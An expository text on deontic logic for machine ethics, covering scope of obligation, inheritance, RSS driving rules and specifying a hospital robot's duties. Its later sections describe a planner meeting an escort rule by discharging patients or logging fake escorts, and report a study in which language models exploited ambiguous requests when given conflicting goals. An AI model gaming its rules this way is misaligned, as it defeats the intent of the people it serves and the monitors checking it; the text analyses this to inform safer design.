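Anyone who builds duties into a machine also has to choose between one rule for everybody and a separate rule for each person. Researchers in machine ethics try to make machines act on ethical principles, and since about 2005 some have used deontic logic to state a machine's duties and work out their consequences. Most of their systems are propositional, so the only way to express "every patient" is to list the patients. The systems with quantifiers differ in where the obligation operator O can appear and in whether inheritance holds in them, so they would lead a machine to different conclusions about ward 3 or Ross's letter.

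### Rules that everyone could follow

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim use quantified modal logic without an obligation operator. They were replying to Michael and Susan Anderson, whose system scored each option against several duties. In the Andersons' example, a patient refuses to take her medication on time. Telling her supervisor scores +1 for doing good and −2 for respecting autonomy. Hooker and Kim objected that such scores would have to depend on how many people benefit. If a company could please 10,000 shareholders by having an innocent manager jailed, violating her autonomy would have to score −10,001 to outweigh their benefit.

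They propose to test the rules that programmers put into the machine. Each rule comes from an action plan, C(a) ⇒ A(a), in which agent a takes condition C as a sufficient reason for action A. The plan passes only if

◇Poss(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

Here ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that" and Poss means "it is physically possible that". Suppose someone steals a watch because she wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole watches, the shop would lock up its watches and she couldn't get away with it. She can't rationally believe otherwise, so her plan fails the test.

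The quantifier is inside both modal operators, so "everyone with those reasons" means everyone who would have them in the imagined situation, regardless of who has them today. In this respect the test resembles a wide-scope obligation.

The restrictor of "every" is downward monotone, so narrowing a plan's condition weakens the claim about what everyone does and usually makes the test easier to pass. An ambulance driver who plans to use the siren whenever it is important to be on time fails, because the city would crack down if every driver did this. If he instead describes his plan as using the siren when heavy traffic makes him late for his boss, he passes, because that rarely happens. Hooker and Kim close this loophole by requiring a plan to be as general as the agent's real reasons. They leave it to human programmers to identify those reasons, so the test's reliability depends on how accurately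 the programmers describe them.

The rules the machine receives are ordinary conditionals, such as "If a patient has consented to notification and misses her medication, inform the supervisor." Such a rule applies to whoever actually meets the condition, as a narrow-scope obligation does. Inheritance doesn't apply, because the rule contains no deontic operator whose content could be weakened.

Hooker (2024), in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI*, keeps the modal tests outside the machine's rule base, which contains only if-then rules. He argues that exceptions don't require a defeasible logic, because a test describes the outcome of reasoning, not the process. Someone must still write the exceptions into a rule's conditions before it is tested. For example, the ban on eating with fingers would have to include an exception for asparagus.

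### Norms as pairs

In *Reified Input/Output logic*, Robaldo and Sun (2017) studied twenty EU directives to work out how to express the general duties that are common in legislation. One requires lawyers to register with the local authority if they want to practise in a member state where they didn't qualify.

Robaldo and Sun start from input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000. It treats a norm as a pair of a condition and a duty, with no truth value. One feeds in the facts, and the system puts out the duties that those facts trigger. Robaldo and Sun add quantifiers in a fixed pattern, shown here in simplified notation:

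∀x(Patient(x), ∃y Escorts(y, x))

This means that, given that x is a patient, it is obligatory that someone escorts x. "Every" has to stand outside the pair so that the condition and the duty concern the same patient. "Some" can stand inside the duty, which leaves open who does the escorting. In a duty about every patient, obligation therefore always has narrow scope relative to "every", and the pattern cannot express a standard covering whoever the patients are in ideal worlds. Robaldo and Sun justify the restriction by pointing to their corpus, where norms typically apply to each member of a class.

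In the ward 3 argument, this logic separates the norms from the duties they produce. A norm extends to a narrower condition only if the narrower condition *logically* implies the original one. "Everyone in ward 3 is a patient" is a fact but not a logical truth, so the norm "Given that x is in ward 3, x ought to be escorted" doesn't follow. But if the facts include that Ada is in ward 3 and that everyone there is a patient, they imply that Ada is a patient, and the system outputs a duty to escort her. So the nurse can conclude that each person now in ward 3 ought to be escorted, but she can't add the notice on the door to the hospital's rules.

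Inheritance is a separate rule that users can include or leave out. Robaldo and Sun report that Parent and van der Torre found counterexamples to it in 2014 and proposed a stricter rule, which allows one duty to replace another only if the two are logically equivalent. The stricter rule blocks the inference from a duty to post the letter to a duty to post or burn it. It also blocks the inference from "collect Ada and take her to X-ray" to "collect Ada".

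A second rule chains norms together. Suppose all lawyers have a duty to run, and those who do run have a duty to wear a red hat. The rule then gives all lawyers a duty to wear a red hat, which is a strange thing to require of a lawyer who doesn't run. Parent and van der Torre's replacement derives only a duty to run *and* wear the hat. This helps only if inheritance is also dropped, since inheritance would derive a separate duty to wear the hat from the combined duty.

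Robaldo and Sun also doubt a rule for reasoning by cases. Suppose killing a dog and robbing a bank each carry two years in prison, and John certainly did one or the other. In SDL with narrow-scope conditionals, it follows that he ought to go to prison. They object that a court needs evidence of which offence he committed.

Robaldo and Sun point out in a shorter position paper that a quantified norm over a finite domain amounts to a list of norms, one for each individual. This is the separate-rule version of the dinner, in which an exception for Ada leaves Ben's ban in place. Some more recent work on rules and exceptions omits quantifiers. Piazza and Sabatini, for instance, use a propositional language, so every diner would need a separate copy of each rule.

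### Duties with a bearer

The formula for escorts doesn't assign the duty to anyone in particular, but other systems attach a bearer to O itself. In 2005, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello used the proof system Athena to mechanise a logic of this kind, a version of John Horty's utilitarian deontic logic. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes their example, in which two robots look after two patients, one on life support and one on expensive pain medication. Possible actions include ending the life support so that five other people can have the patient's organs, and delaying the medication to save money. Athena works out the consequences of several candidate ethical codes, which range from harshly utilitarian to benevolent and lead to different verdicts. If the automated reasoning fails, the robots are to stop and ask a human.

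That example names each robot and each patient, so it needs no quantifier. Inheritance holds in the underlying logic, since an action that guarantees A also guarantees whatever A implies. Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu later worked with a richer system, the deontic cognitive event calculus, which has quantifiers and operators for belief and knowledge. Its obligation operator takes an agent, a time, a condition and an action. The action must be a particular one that is to happen or not happen, so a whole sentence such as "every patient is escorted" can't fill that place, and "every" has to stand outside the duty. "Post it or burn it" can't fill it either, so Ross's conclusion can't be written as a formula in this system.

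Several logics of 2026 have agent-indexed obligations without quantifiers. *Ought implies can* is the principle that people have only those duties they are able to fulfil, and *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) compares versions of it using one operator for each agent, "It ought to be the case for agent i that". The agents are a fixed list of labels. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, derives each agent's obligations from the actions with the highest expected value, and applies the result to the trapped miners. (Blocking neither shaft saves nine people for certain, whereas blocking one at random saves five on average.)

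*Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) indexes O twice, so that O with a→b expresses a duty that a owes to b. Each of these operators obeys the axioms of SDL, including inheritance. The action operator, "a brings it about that", is much weaker and allows only the replacement of logically equivalent sentences, which limits Ross's argument. If Ada owes it to Ben to bring it about that the letter is posted, then by inheritance she owes it to him that the letter is posted or burnt. But it doesn't follow that she owes it to him to *bring it about* that the letter is posted or burnt.

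To say that every nurse has a duty, all these logics need a conjunction with one clause per nurse. Term-modal logic avoids this by letting the index be a variable. Fitting and two colleagues introduced the general idea in 2001, and Stef Frijters has developed deontic versions. "Every nurse ought to escort some patient" can then be:

∀x(Nurse(x) → Oₓ∃y(Patient(y) ∧ Escorts(x, y)))

A quantifier can bind the index of O only from outside, so in a claim about who has a duty, O always falls within the scope of that quantifier. If every nurse has the duty and everyone on the night shift is actually a nurse, then everyone on the night shift has the duty. The quantifier over patients can go on either side of O. Where it stands inside, as here, replacing "patient" with another term requires the relevant inclusion between the two classes to hold in every world that is ideal by that nurse's standard.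 If each person's duties come from such a set of worlds, inheritance holds for each bearer separately.

The index also helps with the maxim that one ought to be wronged rather than wrong someone else. With a single O, Ada's and Ben's duties required the same best worlds to contain opposite wrongs. If each agent has their own O, the worlds that are best by that agent's standard can be ones where the other agent wrongs them.

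### Writing every reading in one language

LogiKEy, a framework by Christoph Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, lets the user choose the deontic logic. It translates deontic formulas into higher-order logic so that existing theorem provers can work on them. Higher-order logic allows quantification over properties and functions as well as individuals. In the translation, a sentence becomes a function from worlds to truth values, and SDL's clause for O becomes a one-line definition. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) mentions an early example of this technique, a conditional deontic logic that Benzmüller, Ali Farjami and Parent implemented in the prover Isabelle/HOL in 2018.

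Users of such a language can put O on either side of a quantifier, give it an agent as an argument, and define the actual-world restrictor @. The simplest translation has a constant domain, which an existence predicate turns into a varying one. Whether inheritance holds depends on the definition of O, so users can change the definition and rerun the same argument. For the ward 3 argument with SDL's O, a prover can derive the conclusion from an ideal inclusion, and a model finder can look for a countermodel like the painter's when the inclusion is only actual. But a proof shows only what follows from the formulas, not whether they express the intended reading. This limit matters for work such as *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025), which analyses the modal notions in a long piece of legislation.

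*Obligation-Producing Actions* also combines O with quantifiers, using the largely first-order language of the situation calculus. Its O is a quantifier over accessible situations, so inheritance holds and other quantifiers can stand on either side of it. The paper's main technical result extends regression to obligations. Regression turns a question about what holds after a series of actions into one about the initial situation, so a program can work out what a robot ought to do after ten actions without simulating all of them.

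*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses answer set programming, in which a program's solutions are sets of facts that satisfy its rules. Solvers normally replace a rule about x with one instance for each individual, so a general duty again becomes a list, this time generated by the computer.

### The RSS driving rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a proposal by Mobileye, a company that Intel owned, for rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised part of it. The rules, in brief, are:

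1. Do not hit another car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right-of-way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.
6. To change lanes, you needn't wait forever for a perfect gap.

They left out rules 4 and 5 as too vague.

Their logic is Horty's dominance act utilitarianism (DAU). It represents time as a tree of moments that branches towards the future, and a *history* is one complete path through the tree. The remaining definitions are:

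- An action at a moment is the set of histories that it leaves open.
- An agent sees to it that A when A is true on every history that its action leaves open.
- One action dominates another when its results are at least as good whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not the case.
- An action is optimal when no other action dominates it.
- An agent ought to see to it that A when every optimal action guarantees A.

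Suppose a car reaches a junction at the same time as another car, and the outcomes have these values:

| Action | Other car stops | Other car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| brake | 5 | 5 |
| drive on | 10 | 0 |

Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal and the car has no duty to brake. If driving on were worth only 4 when the other car stops, braking would dominate and the car ought to brake.

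DAU validates inheritance even when the implication isn't a logical one. If B is true on every open history where A is true, then a duty to see to it that A implies a duty to see to it that B. The optimal histories serve as the ideal worlds, but because they are all still open, they share the same past, as Jeffery wanted. An inclusion that nobody can now change therefore counts as an ideal inclusion.

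Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also use a stricter notion of action, on which an agent *deliberately* sees to it that A only if A could have turned out false. Inheritance fails for deliberate action. Someone who deliberately posts a letter can't also deliberately see to it that she either posts it or doesn't, because that couldn't have turned out false.

These two notions give rule 1 two versions. In the first, the car ought to see to it that it doesn't hit the car in front. In the second, it ought to see to it that it doesn't *deliberately* hit the car in front. If a collision has become unavoidable, the first duty lapses because no action can guarantee that the car avoids it, but the second remains and the car trivially fulfils it. The second is also easier to meet over a long stretch of road, where no single action can guarantee that the car never hits anyone.

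### Every other car

DAU has the symbols ∀ and ∃, but they range over histories. To express "every car", Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a finite conjunction over a fixed set of agents. Their first version of the ban in rule 3 gives each car α a duty not to take the right-of-way, where α takes it if

α proceeds ∧ ¬(β gives way to α ∧ γ gives way to α ∧ ...)

"Every car" is thus outside O, so each car has its own obligation, while "every other car" is inside. Moving the inner list outside O would make no difference by itself, because α ought to see to it that β and γ both give way exactly when it ought to see to it that β does and ought to see to it that γ does. The list also has no restrictor, because it names the same cars on every history. A more realistic rule would cover only the cars near the junction when α arrives, and these may differ between histories. Whether "near the junction" is inside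 or outside O would then matter.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that this version has an unwelcome consequence:

1. The car ought to see to it that it doesn't proceed or everyone else gives way.
2. The car is skidding on a wet road, so it proceeds on every open history.
3. So the car ought to see to it that everyone else gives way.

This is unreasonable, since the car has no control over the others. The argument depends on neither scope nor inheritance. Once the car is bound to proceed, "It doesn't proceed or everyone else gives way" is true on exactly the same open histories as "Everyone else gives way", and in DAU, sentences true on the same open histories express the same duty. Cariani's resolution semantics rejects inheritance but would allow a similar step, because it too depends only on which options make a sentence true. The rule that Parent and van der Torre put in place of inheritance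 would block the step, because the two sentences aren't *logically* equivalent.

The skidding car acquires the odd duty only if the original duty still holds. In DAU, an agent can't have a duty that none of its actions would fulfil. If the other drivers are free to keep going, the car can't guarantee line 1, so the original duty lapses. The problem comes from specifying rule 3 as a duty that always holds.

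### Repairing the right-of-way rule

Under the refined rule, each car ought to see to it that whenever it has not been granted the right-of-way, it doesn't proceed. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this a "more passive attitude". But "if not granted, it doesn't proceed" is equivalent to "it doesn't proceed or it has been granted the right-of-way", which has the same form as line 1. If the car is skidding and the rule is still in force, then the car ought to see to it that it has been granted the right-of-way. The refinement changes how the rule describes the other cars' consent but doesn't block the inference.

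DAU's conditional obligation, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use for rule 6, would work better here. "Given that it has not been granted the right-of-way, the car ought to see to it that it doesn't proceed" puts only "it doesn't proceed" inside the duty. When the car skids, that duty lapses, and it contains no second alternative that the car would still have to satisfy.

Another difficulty is that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, following common practice in verification, let the truth of a simple sentence depend only on the moment, whereas Horty lets it depend on both the moment and the history. "The car is proceeding" then has the same truth value on every history through the present moment, so the car ought to see to it that it is proceeding exactly when it is. In general, a present-tense sentence ought to be true exactly when it is true, as in the deontic collapse. The refined rule uses "always",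 which includes the present, so a car that is already taking the right-of-way no longer has the duty it is breaking. Starting the rule at the next moment would at least preserve the car's duty for the future.

Their other amendment to rule 3 does depend on scope. If no car takes or gives the right-of-way, traffic stops. So they add a duty for the cars as a group to see to it that α or β or γ, and so on, has the right-of-way. The disjunction has to be inside the scope of O, because otherwise the rule would mean that there is a particular car to which the group must give way, the same mistake as in the example of the lifeguard and the two swimmers. The duty also has to belong to the group, since no car can guarantee the result alone.

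### Accidents between other cars

RSS makes a car responsible only for accidents between itself and others. But a car that brakes repeatedly may cause the driver behind to do the same, until a third car hits the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that a car *facilitates* such an accident when it deliberately sees to it that the accident happens. A car refrains from facilitating the accident when it deliberately sees to it that it doesn't facilitate it. On their reading, RSS lets a car refrain from refraining. In the logic of deliberate action, this is equivalent to facilitating the accident, so on this reading RSS lets cars facilitate accidents.

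This result requires only replacing one sentence with a logically equivalent one, so it doesn't depend on scope or inheritance. It doesn't involve a quantifier either, because "an accident between two other cars" is a single sentence letter. The derivation also adds less than it seems to, because permission in DAU is just the absence of a contrary duty. If RSS imposes no duty about other people's accidents, it already permits a car to facilitate them. The equivalence does rule out a middle position in which a car declines to refrain but isn't responsible for the result.

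The rule applies to every pair of cars that includes α, but it is faulty because it doesn't also apply to other pairs. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS must account for longer-range interactions, but they don't propose a formula.

### Checking a controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a model checker, a program that determines whether a car has a duty to bring about A. It represents the car as a network of states with weighted transitions. For each available action, it calculates the best and worst values that can follow. It discards any action whose best value is lower than another action's worst, then tests whether all the remaining actions guarantee A. It does not check whether the car fulfills the duty.

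Dominance act utilitarianism (DAU) has been applied to a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. Except in the state where it stays off the highway, the car had no duty to avoid collisions forever, because another driver could always hit it. Surprisingly, it lacked this duty even *given* that no collision ever happens, although "It ought to be that A, given A" is always true in the preference semantics for conditional obligation. In DAU, the condition affects which actions are optimal, but the duty holds only if those actions guarantee A on all their histories, including those where the condition fails.

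Rule 6, which permits a car not to *deliberately* wait for the right-of-way, held trivially. In the tested state, the car waits on every history, so it can't do otherwise and its waiting isn't deliberate.

They then modified the controller to include a second car's actions. With a high enough weight on yielding, the first car had a duty to avoid a collision at the next moment. When they changed the weights to make not yielding optimal, it lost that duty and gained permission to drive aggressively. They also treated the car as an ambulance, and weights that favoured cautious cruising removed its permission to leave the highway early. These results show a designer which duties follow from a set of weights. But the second car appears only through its effects on the first, and none of these checks covers the right-of-way rule, which depends on the phrase "every other car".

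### Duties over time

Temporal operators also raise questions of scope, because "always" quantifies over moments. "The robot ought always to keep the door shut" can mean that the door is always shut on every ideal history, or that at each moment the robot ought to keep the door shut. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that such readings can differ even over one step. If a car ought now to see to it that it is in the exit lane at the next moment, it doesn't follow that at the next moment it ought to be in the exit lane, because the car may do something else first and end up where a different course is best. The inference is valid if the car acts optimally now.

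They prove a similar result about duties that someone can put off. Suppose Ben ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and makes sure he doesn't go today. He ought to go tomorrow if not going today was an optimal choice, but if it wasn't, the duty may disappear, which seems backwards.

Researchers have continued to combine obligation and time. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) adds time to a logic of agency like Horty's, and *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) brings deontic constraints to agents that learn from rewards. *Formal Raising* (2026), which proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, describes a deontic temporal logic by Priya and Rao for verifying properties such as fairness and explainability. A fairness requirement applies to a group of people, so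 whoever writes it has to decide whether "every applicant" means those in the data or anyone who might apply.

*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) applies deontic temporal logic to a study that infers people's mental health from their financial data. It turns obligations and prohibitions into logical constraints for a verifier. If the verifier requires every possible run of the system to satisfy a constraint, the possible runs take the place of the ideal worlds. A rule about patients would then extend to everyone in ward 3 only if everyone there were a patient on every possible run. A log showing that everyone there had always been a patient wouldn't be enough. Such a constraint also serves only part of O's purpose, because a run that breaks it fails verification and the constraint doesn't specify what the system ought to do next.

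## From a written rule to a formula: specifying a hospital robot's duties

A hospital's handbook contains the sentences "Every patient ought to be escorted" and "Some nurse ought to be alerted", and an engineer has to turn them into formulas for the robot. The first is about today's appointments, and the robot has until 18:00 to comply. The second applies because a medicine fridge broke down at 8:00, and the robot has until 8:05. "Nurse" means a nurse on duty, and "escorted" means that the robot has accompanied the person at least once today.

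The possible worlds are the ways the day could go from 8:00 on, with the same people in all of them. Predicates outside O, and those marked with @, describe the situation at 8:00. Unmarked predicates inside O describe the situation at the deadline.

The hospital also runs a monitor, a program that tracks the robot's actions and reports violations. At the deadline, the monitor can check whether the actual day has gone as the rule requires, but it can't observe ideal worlds.

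| Formula | Whom the duty concerns | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| O∀x(Patient(x) → Escorted(x)) | whoever is a patient at 18:00 | someone on the 18:00 patient list has had no escort |
| ∀x(Patient(x) → O Escorted(x)) | each patient at 8:00 | someone on the 8:00 patient list has had no escort |
| O∃x(Nurse(x) ∧ Alerted(x)) | no particular nurse | nobody on the 8:05 roster has had an alert |
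| ∃x(Nurse(x) ∧ O Alerted(x)) | a particular nurse on duty at 8:00 | that nurse has had no alert, even if others have |
| O∃x(@Nurse(x) ∧ Alerted(x)) | the nurses on duty at 8:00, any of whom will do | nobody on the 8:00 roster has had an alert |

The table leaves out O∀x(@Patient(x) → Escorted(x)), which is equivalent to the second formula because the domain is constant.

If nobody arrives or leaves, the formulas in the first two rows give the same result, so a trial on a quiet day won't show which one the engineer has used. But suppose Ada and Ben are the patients at 8:00, the hospital discharges Ben and admits Carla at noon, and the robot escorts only Ada. On the wide reading, the violation is Carla's missing escort. On the narrow reading, the violation is Ben's missing escort, because the robot owed him one that morning and never provided it.

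The nurse rule probably needs the wide reading. If the robot alerts Nora at 8:01 and her shift ends at 8:03, it has met the duty in the last row, but nobody then on shift knows about the fridge. The narrow reading would suit a duty to alert the one nurse with the key to the spare fridge, but the formula doesn't identify her, so the engineer would have to give the monitor her name.

### A planner that discharges the patients

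A hospital without patients trivially fulfils the wide-scope escort rule, which matters if the robot can influence who counts as a patient.

Suppose the robot can fill in discharge forms, which take one minute each, while an escort takes 20 minutes. Its planner looks for the quickest way to make the sentence inside the wide-scope obligation true by 18:00. With Ada and Ben as the only patients, it has these plans:

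| Plan | Robot's time | Violations, wide reading | Violations, narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| escort both | 40 minutes | none | none |
| escort Ada, discharge Ben | 21 minutes | none | Ben |
| discharge both | 2 minutes | none | Ada and Ben |

The planner discharges both patients and escorts nobody. It complies by making the "if" part false, which Broome's wide-scope requirements also allow. The formula may still correctly describe the ideal worlds, where doctors discharge only people who are well. The planner goes wrong because it treats satisfying this one formula as enough to make a day ideal.

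On the narrow reading, the robot can't escape its duty to someone by discharging them after 8:00, because the duty already exists. But it could discharge everyone at 7:55, and it owes nothing to Carla, who arrives at noon. The engineer could instead apply the narrow rule at every moment and keep each duty in force after the person is discharged. That covers Carla, but the robot could then save time by refusing to admit her. A safer design also denies the robot any control over admissions and discharges.

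Monotonicity shows which changes to guard against. The restrictor of "every" is downward monotone, so a planner can make that rule easier to satisfy by shrinking the set of patients. The restrictor of "some" is upward monotone, so the planner can make that rule easier to satisfy by enlarging the set of nurses, for instance by adding to the roster a porter who has already heard about the fridge. The main predicate is upward monotone in both rules, so broadening what it covers also makes them easier to satisfy. Because this predicate is inside O on every reading, no choice of scope stops a robot from broadening it, for instance by logging an "escort" whenever it passes a patient in the corridor.

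The same risk arises if the robot learns from rewards. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that engineers can build an obligation into a controller's objective. They compare designing obligations to reward shaping, the practice of adjusting the rewards a system learns from.

A robot that takes instructions in English can also pick the reading that suits its own goal. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, gave models a goal that conflicted with an ambiguous request. In one scenario, the model was told to keep as many objects as possible but had to comply when a user asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and it typically did so even when it had 10,000. It always answered "more than one" when asked separately what the user wanted.

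The study also tested rules of the form "if A and B or C", which can be read as "(A and B) or C" or as "A and (B or C)". Each rule appeared twice with the payoffs swapped, so a model that always chose the same reading would gain nothing on average. Several of the stronger models did gain, but even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gained the most, was far from exploiting every case. The prompts supplied the conflicting goal, so these results don't show that models look for loopholes unprompted. But a robot with orders to save its battery could do something similar with "every patient", choosing the wide reading on days with many discharges and the narrow one on days with many admissions.

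### Where the robot's inclusions come from

The robot will also need to apply its rules to people described in other ways, such as "in ward 3". As before, replacing a predicate outside O requires an actual inclusion, and replacing one inside O requires an ideal inclusion. The wording of a sentence like "Everyone in ward 3 is a patient" doesn't show which kind of inclusion it states, but a program can record where the sentence came from.

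| Source | What it supplies | With the wide escort rule | With the narrow escort rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| cameras and current records | everyone in ward 3 is a patient | nothing about ward 3 | each person now in ward 3 ought to be escorted |
| a hospital rule | only patients are to be in ward 3 | it ought to be that everyone in ward 3 is escorted | nothing about ward 3 |
| a definition | every inpatient is a patient | it ought to be that every inpatient is escorted | each current inpatient ought to be escorted |

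Definitions usually come from the robot's ontology, a machine-readable description of its concepts and how they are related. Not every entry in an ontology is a definition. "Everyone wearing a wristband is a patient" may be stored in the same format as "Every inpatient is a patient", but it describes a practice, and a visitor could pick up a wristband. If an engineer marks the wristband entry as necessary, the specification will entitle that visitor to an escort.

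A pattern the robot has learned may not hold even in every actual case. If 98% of people in hospital gowns are patients, the robot can't conclude that everyone in a gown ought to be escorted. It has to find out whether the person in front of it is a patient.

For the nurse rule, suppose badge readers show that every nurse on duty at 8:00 is on the second floor. On the narrow reading, someone on the second floor ought to be alerted. With the actual-world restrictor, it ought to be that one of the people who were on that floor at 8:00 is alerted. The robot can use either conclusion to decide where to go. Neither follows on the wide reading, because the nurse alerted in an ideal course of the day may be one who comes on duty at 8:03.

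As with the late escorts, sensor data never justify replacing the main predicate. If the west lift is broken, everyone the robot escorts will use the east lift, but a robot that inferred a duty from this would keep avoiding the west lift even after it was repaired. By contrast, if escorting someone by definition involves being near them, then every patient ought to have the robot near them at some point.

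### An exception and a choice

The handbook also requires the robot to keep away from patients in isolation, so that it doesn't carry infections between wards. If the engineer simply adds this to the narrow escort rule, the robot ought both to escort an isolated patient and not to, which axiom D rules out. A conditional obligation could handle the exception, but an explicit "unless" clause is easier for a monitor to check:

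- ∀x(Patient(x) ∧ ¬Isolated(x) → O Escorted(x))
- ∀x(Patient(x) ∧ Isolated(x) → O¬Near(x))

The exception blocks some of the earlier inferences. "Every inpatient is a patient" is still true by definition, but it no longer follows that every inpatient ought to be escorted, because some inpatients may be in isolation. To draw that conclusion, the robot now needs the premise that no inpatient is in isolation, which only current records could supply.

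If Ben's record doesn't say whether he is in isolation, neither rule yields a duty concerning him. Many programs fill such gaps by treating whatever they can't prove as false. The robot would then have a duty to escort Ben, which the program would withdraw if a late test result put him in isolation. The hospital has to decide whether to risk having the robot escort him before such a result arrives, because logic doesn't determine the answer.

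The last rule concerns falls: if a patient falls, the robot ought to stay with them or alert a nurse. Suppose Ada, who is in isolation, falls. The robot can reason as follows:

1. Ada is a patient in isolation, according to her record.
2. The robot ought not to be near her: O¬Near(Ada).
3. Staying with someone involves being near them, by definition, so it ought not to stay with her: O¬Stay(Ada).
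4. Ada has fallen, so O(Stay(Ada) ∨ ∃y(Nurse(y) ∧ Alerted(y))).
5. So O∃y(Nurse(y) ∧ Alerted(y)).

Line 5 is the wide-scope nurse rule, so the robot may alert any nurse on duty. The step to line 5 needs the O in line 3. If Ada weren't in isolation and the robot left her, its absence wouldn't imply a duty to alert a nurse, because it might stay with her in some ideal worlds. The monitor would still report a violation if the robot neither stayed with her nor alerted a nurse in time.

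The robot also shouldn't treat the formula in line 4 as permission to choose. Suppose Ada isn't in isolation and a doctor has ordered the robot to stay with her. O Stay(Ada) implies the formula in line 4 by inheritance, as in Ross's letter example. A robot that treated the formula as a choice would alert a nurse and leave. If the hospital wants to offer a choice, the engineer should add the permissions explicitly. The permission to stay must exclude patients in isolation, or it will contradict line 3.

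### Finding the wrong reading with a tool

Few ward managers can tell whether a formula expresses the rule they meant, but they can say whether a particular conclusion should follow from the rule. A theorem prover can then look for a proof of that conclusion from the formula, and a model finder can look for a countermodel.

Two tests distinguish the readings of the escort rule, written here as R:

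| Formula to test | R is wide | R is narrow |
|---|---|---|
| R ∧ Patient(Ada) → O Escorted(Ada) | countermodel | proof |
| R ∧ O Patient(Ben) → O Escorted(Ben) | proof | countermodel |

In the first test, Ada is a patient at 8:00. The countermodel for the wide reading needs only one person and two worlds. Ada is a patient in the actual world, but in the ideal world nobody is a patient and the robot escorts nobody. This model shows the planning fault, so a manager who sees it can object before anyone builds the robot. In the second test, Ben ought to be a patient by 18:00, but the hospital has wrongly turned him away. A manager who wants the conclusions from both tests needs to give the robot both rules.

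The nurse rule has three readings and also needs two tests. Let R now be the nurse rule, and let S say that Nora and Omar are the only nurses on duty at 8:00:

- R ∧ S → O Alerted(Nora) ∨ O Alerted(Omar)
- R ∧ S → O(Alerted(Nora) ∨ Alerted(Omar))

The narrow reading passes both tests. The reading with the actual-world restrictor passes only the second, because Nora may get the alert in one ideal world and Omar in another. The wide reading fails both, because a third nurse may be on duty by 8:05.

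These tests work only if the user enters the facts correctly. Tools for modal logic often let users assert a sentence either at the actual world or at every world. If someone asserts Patient(Ada) at every world, Ada is a patient in the ideal worlds too, and the wide reading wrongly passes the first test. Similarly, asserting a camera observation at every world turns an inclusion that holds at the actual world into a necessary one.

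A model finder also checks only models up to a certain size. If it finds no countermodel with five people and five worlds, there may still be a larger one, so the user needs a proof to be sure that the conclusion follows.

### Can a language model write the formulas?

Writing formulas by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) mentions anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can do some or all of the work.

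A translator first has to recognise which sentences state duties. "You must be tired after your operation" contains "must" but doesn't state a duty. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, took 445 sentences from each of several datasets and asked models whether each was deontic, with and without "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". One pair was "I play with the boy's cars" and "I must play with the boy's cars". Without these words, each of six models classified at most 4% of everyday sentences as deontic. With them, the figure ranged from 54% for Llama 3.1 8B to 98% for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini exceeded 90%, the figure the paper's abstract gives for language models in general.

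People respond to these words too, but less strongly. Park and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how clearly such sentences implied an obligation. For everyday sentences, adding "must" raised their average rating from 1.90 to 3.33 out of 5, while GPT-4o's score rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

The wording of the question may explain part of the effect, since it is reasonable to call a sentence with "must" deontic even if nobody is obliged to play with toy cars. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the modal words. Adding two positive examples, two negative ones and a request to reason also reduced the models' average rate of positive answers for everyday sentences with modal words from 88% to 28%, while the rate for sentences about duties stayed at 95%.

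The next step is to distinguish obligations from permissions and prohibitions. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small model, Mistral 7B, classified 443 rules from institutional policies with 86.9% accuracy. It misread 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations. In a hospital, this kind of error could turn "Visitors may be escorted" into a duty. A simple statistical classifier that used word counts and a few deontic markers was 90.3% accurate on the same rules.

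Horner and colleagues found that models chose the right deontic operator more reliably than they translated whole rules. The models translated complaint-handling rules from an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic, which allows one rule to defeat another. When compared with expert translations, every obligation, permission and prohibition had the right label. But in the most precise configuration, only 81% of the generated rules fully matched an expert's, and no configuration reproduced more than 69% of the experts' rules.

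Experts also disagree with one another. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders separately translated the same provisions of Australian copyright law. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. After the coders agreed on a vocabulary, 26% to 53% did. A model's score therefore partly measures whether its output matches one expert's interpretation.

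In Horner and colleagues' notation, obligation applies only to a simple statement or its negation, as in this simplified rule:

complaint(X), resolution(X) ⇒ [O] informResolution(X)

The notation places the conditions outside the obligation, so it can't express a wide-scope duty such as O∀x(Patient(x) → Escorted(x)). The model therefore never has to select a scope.

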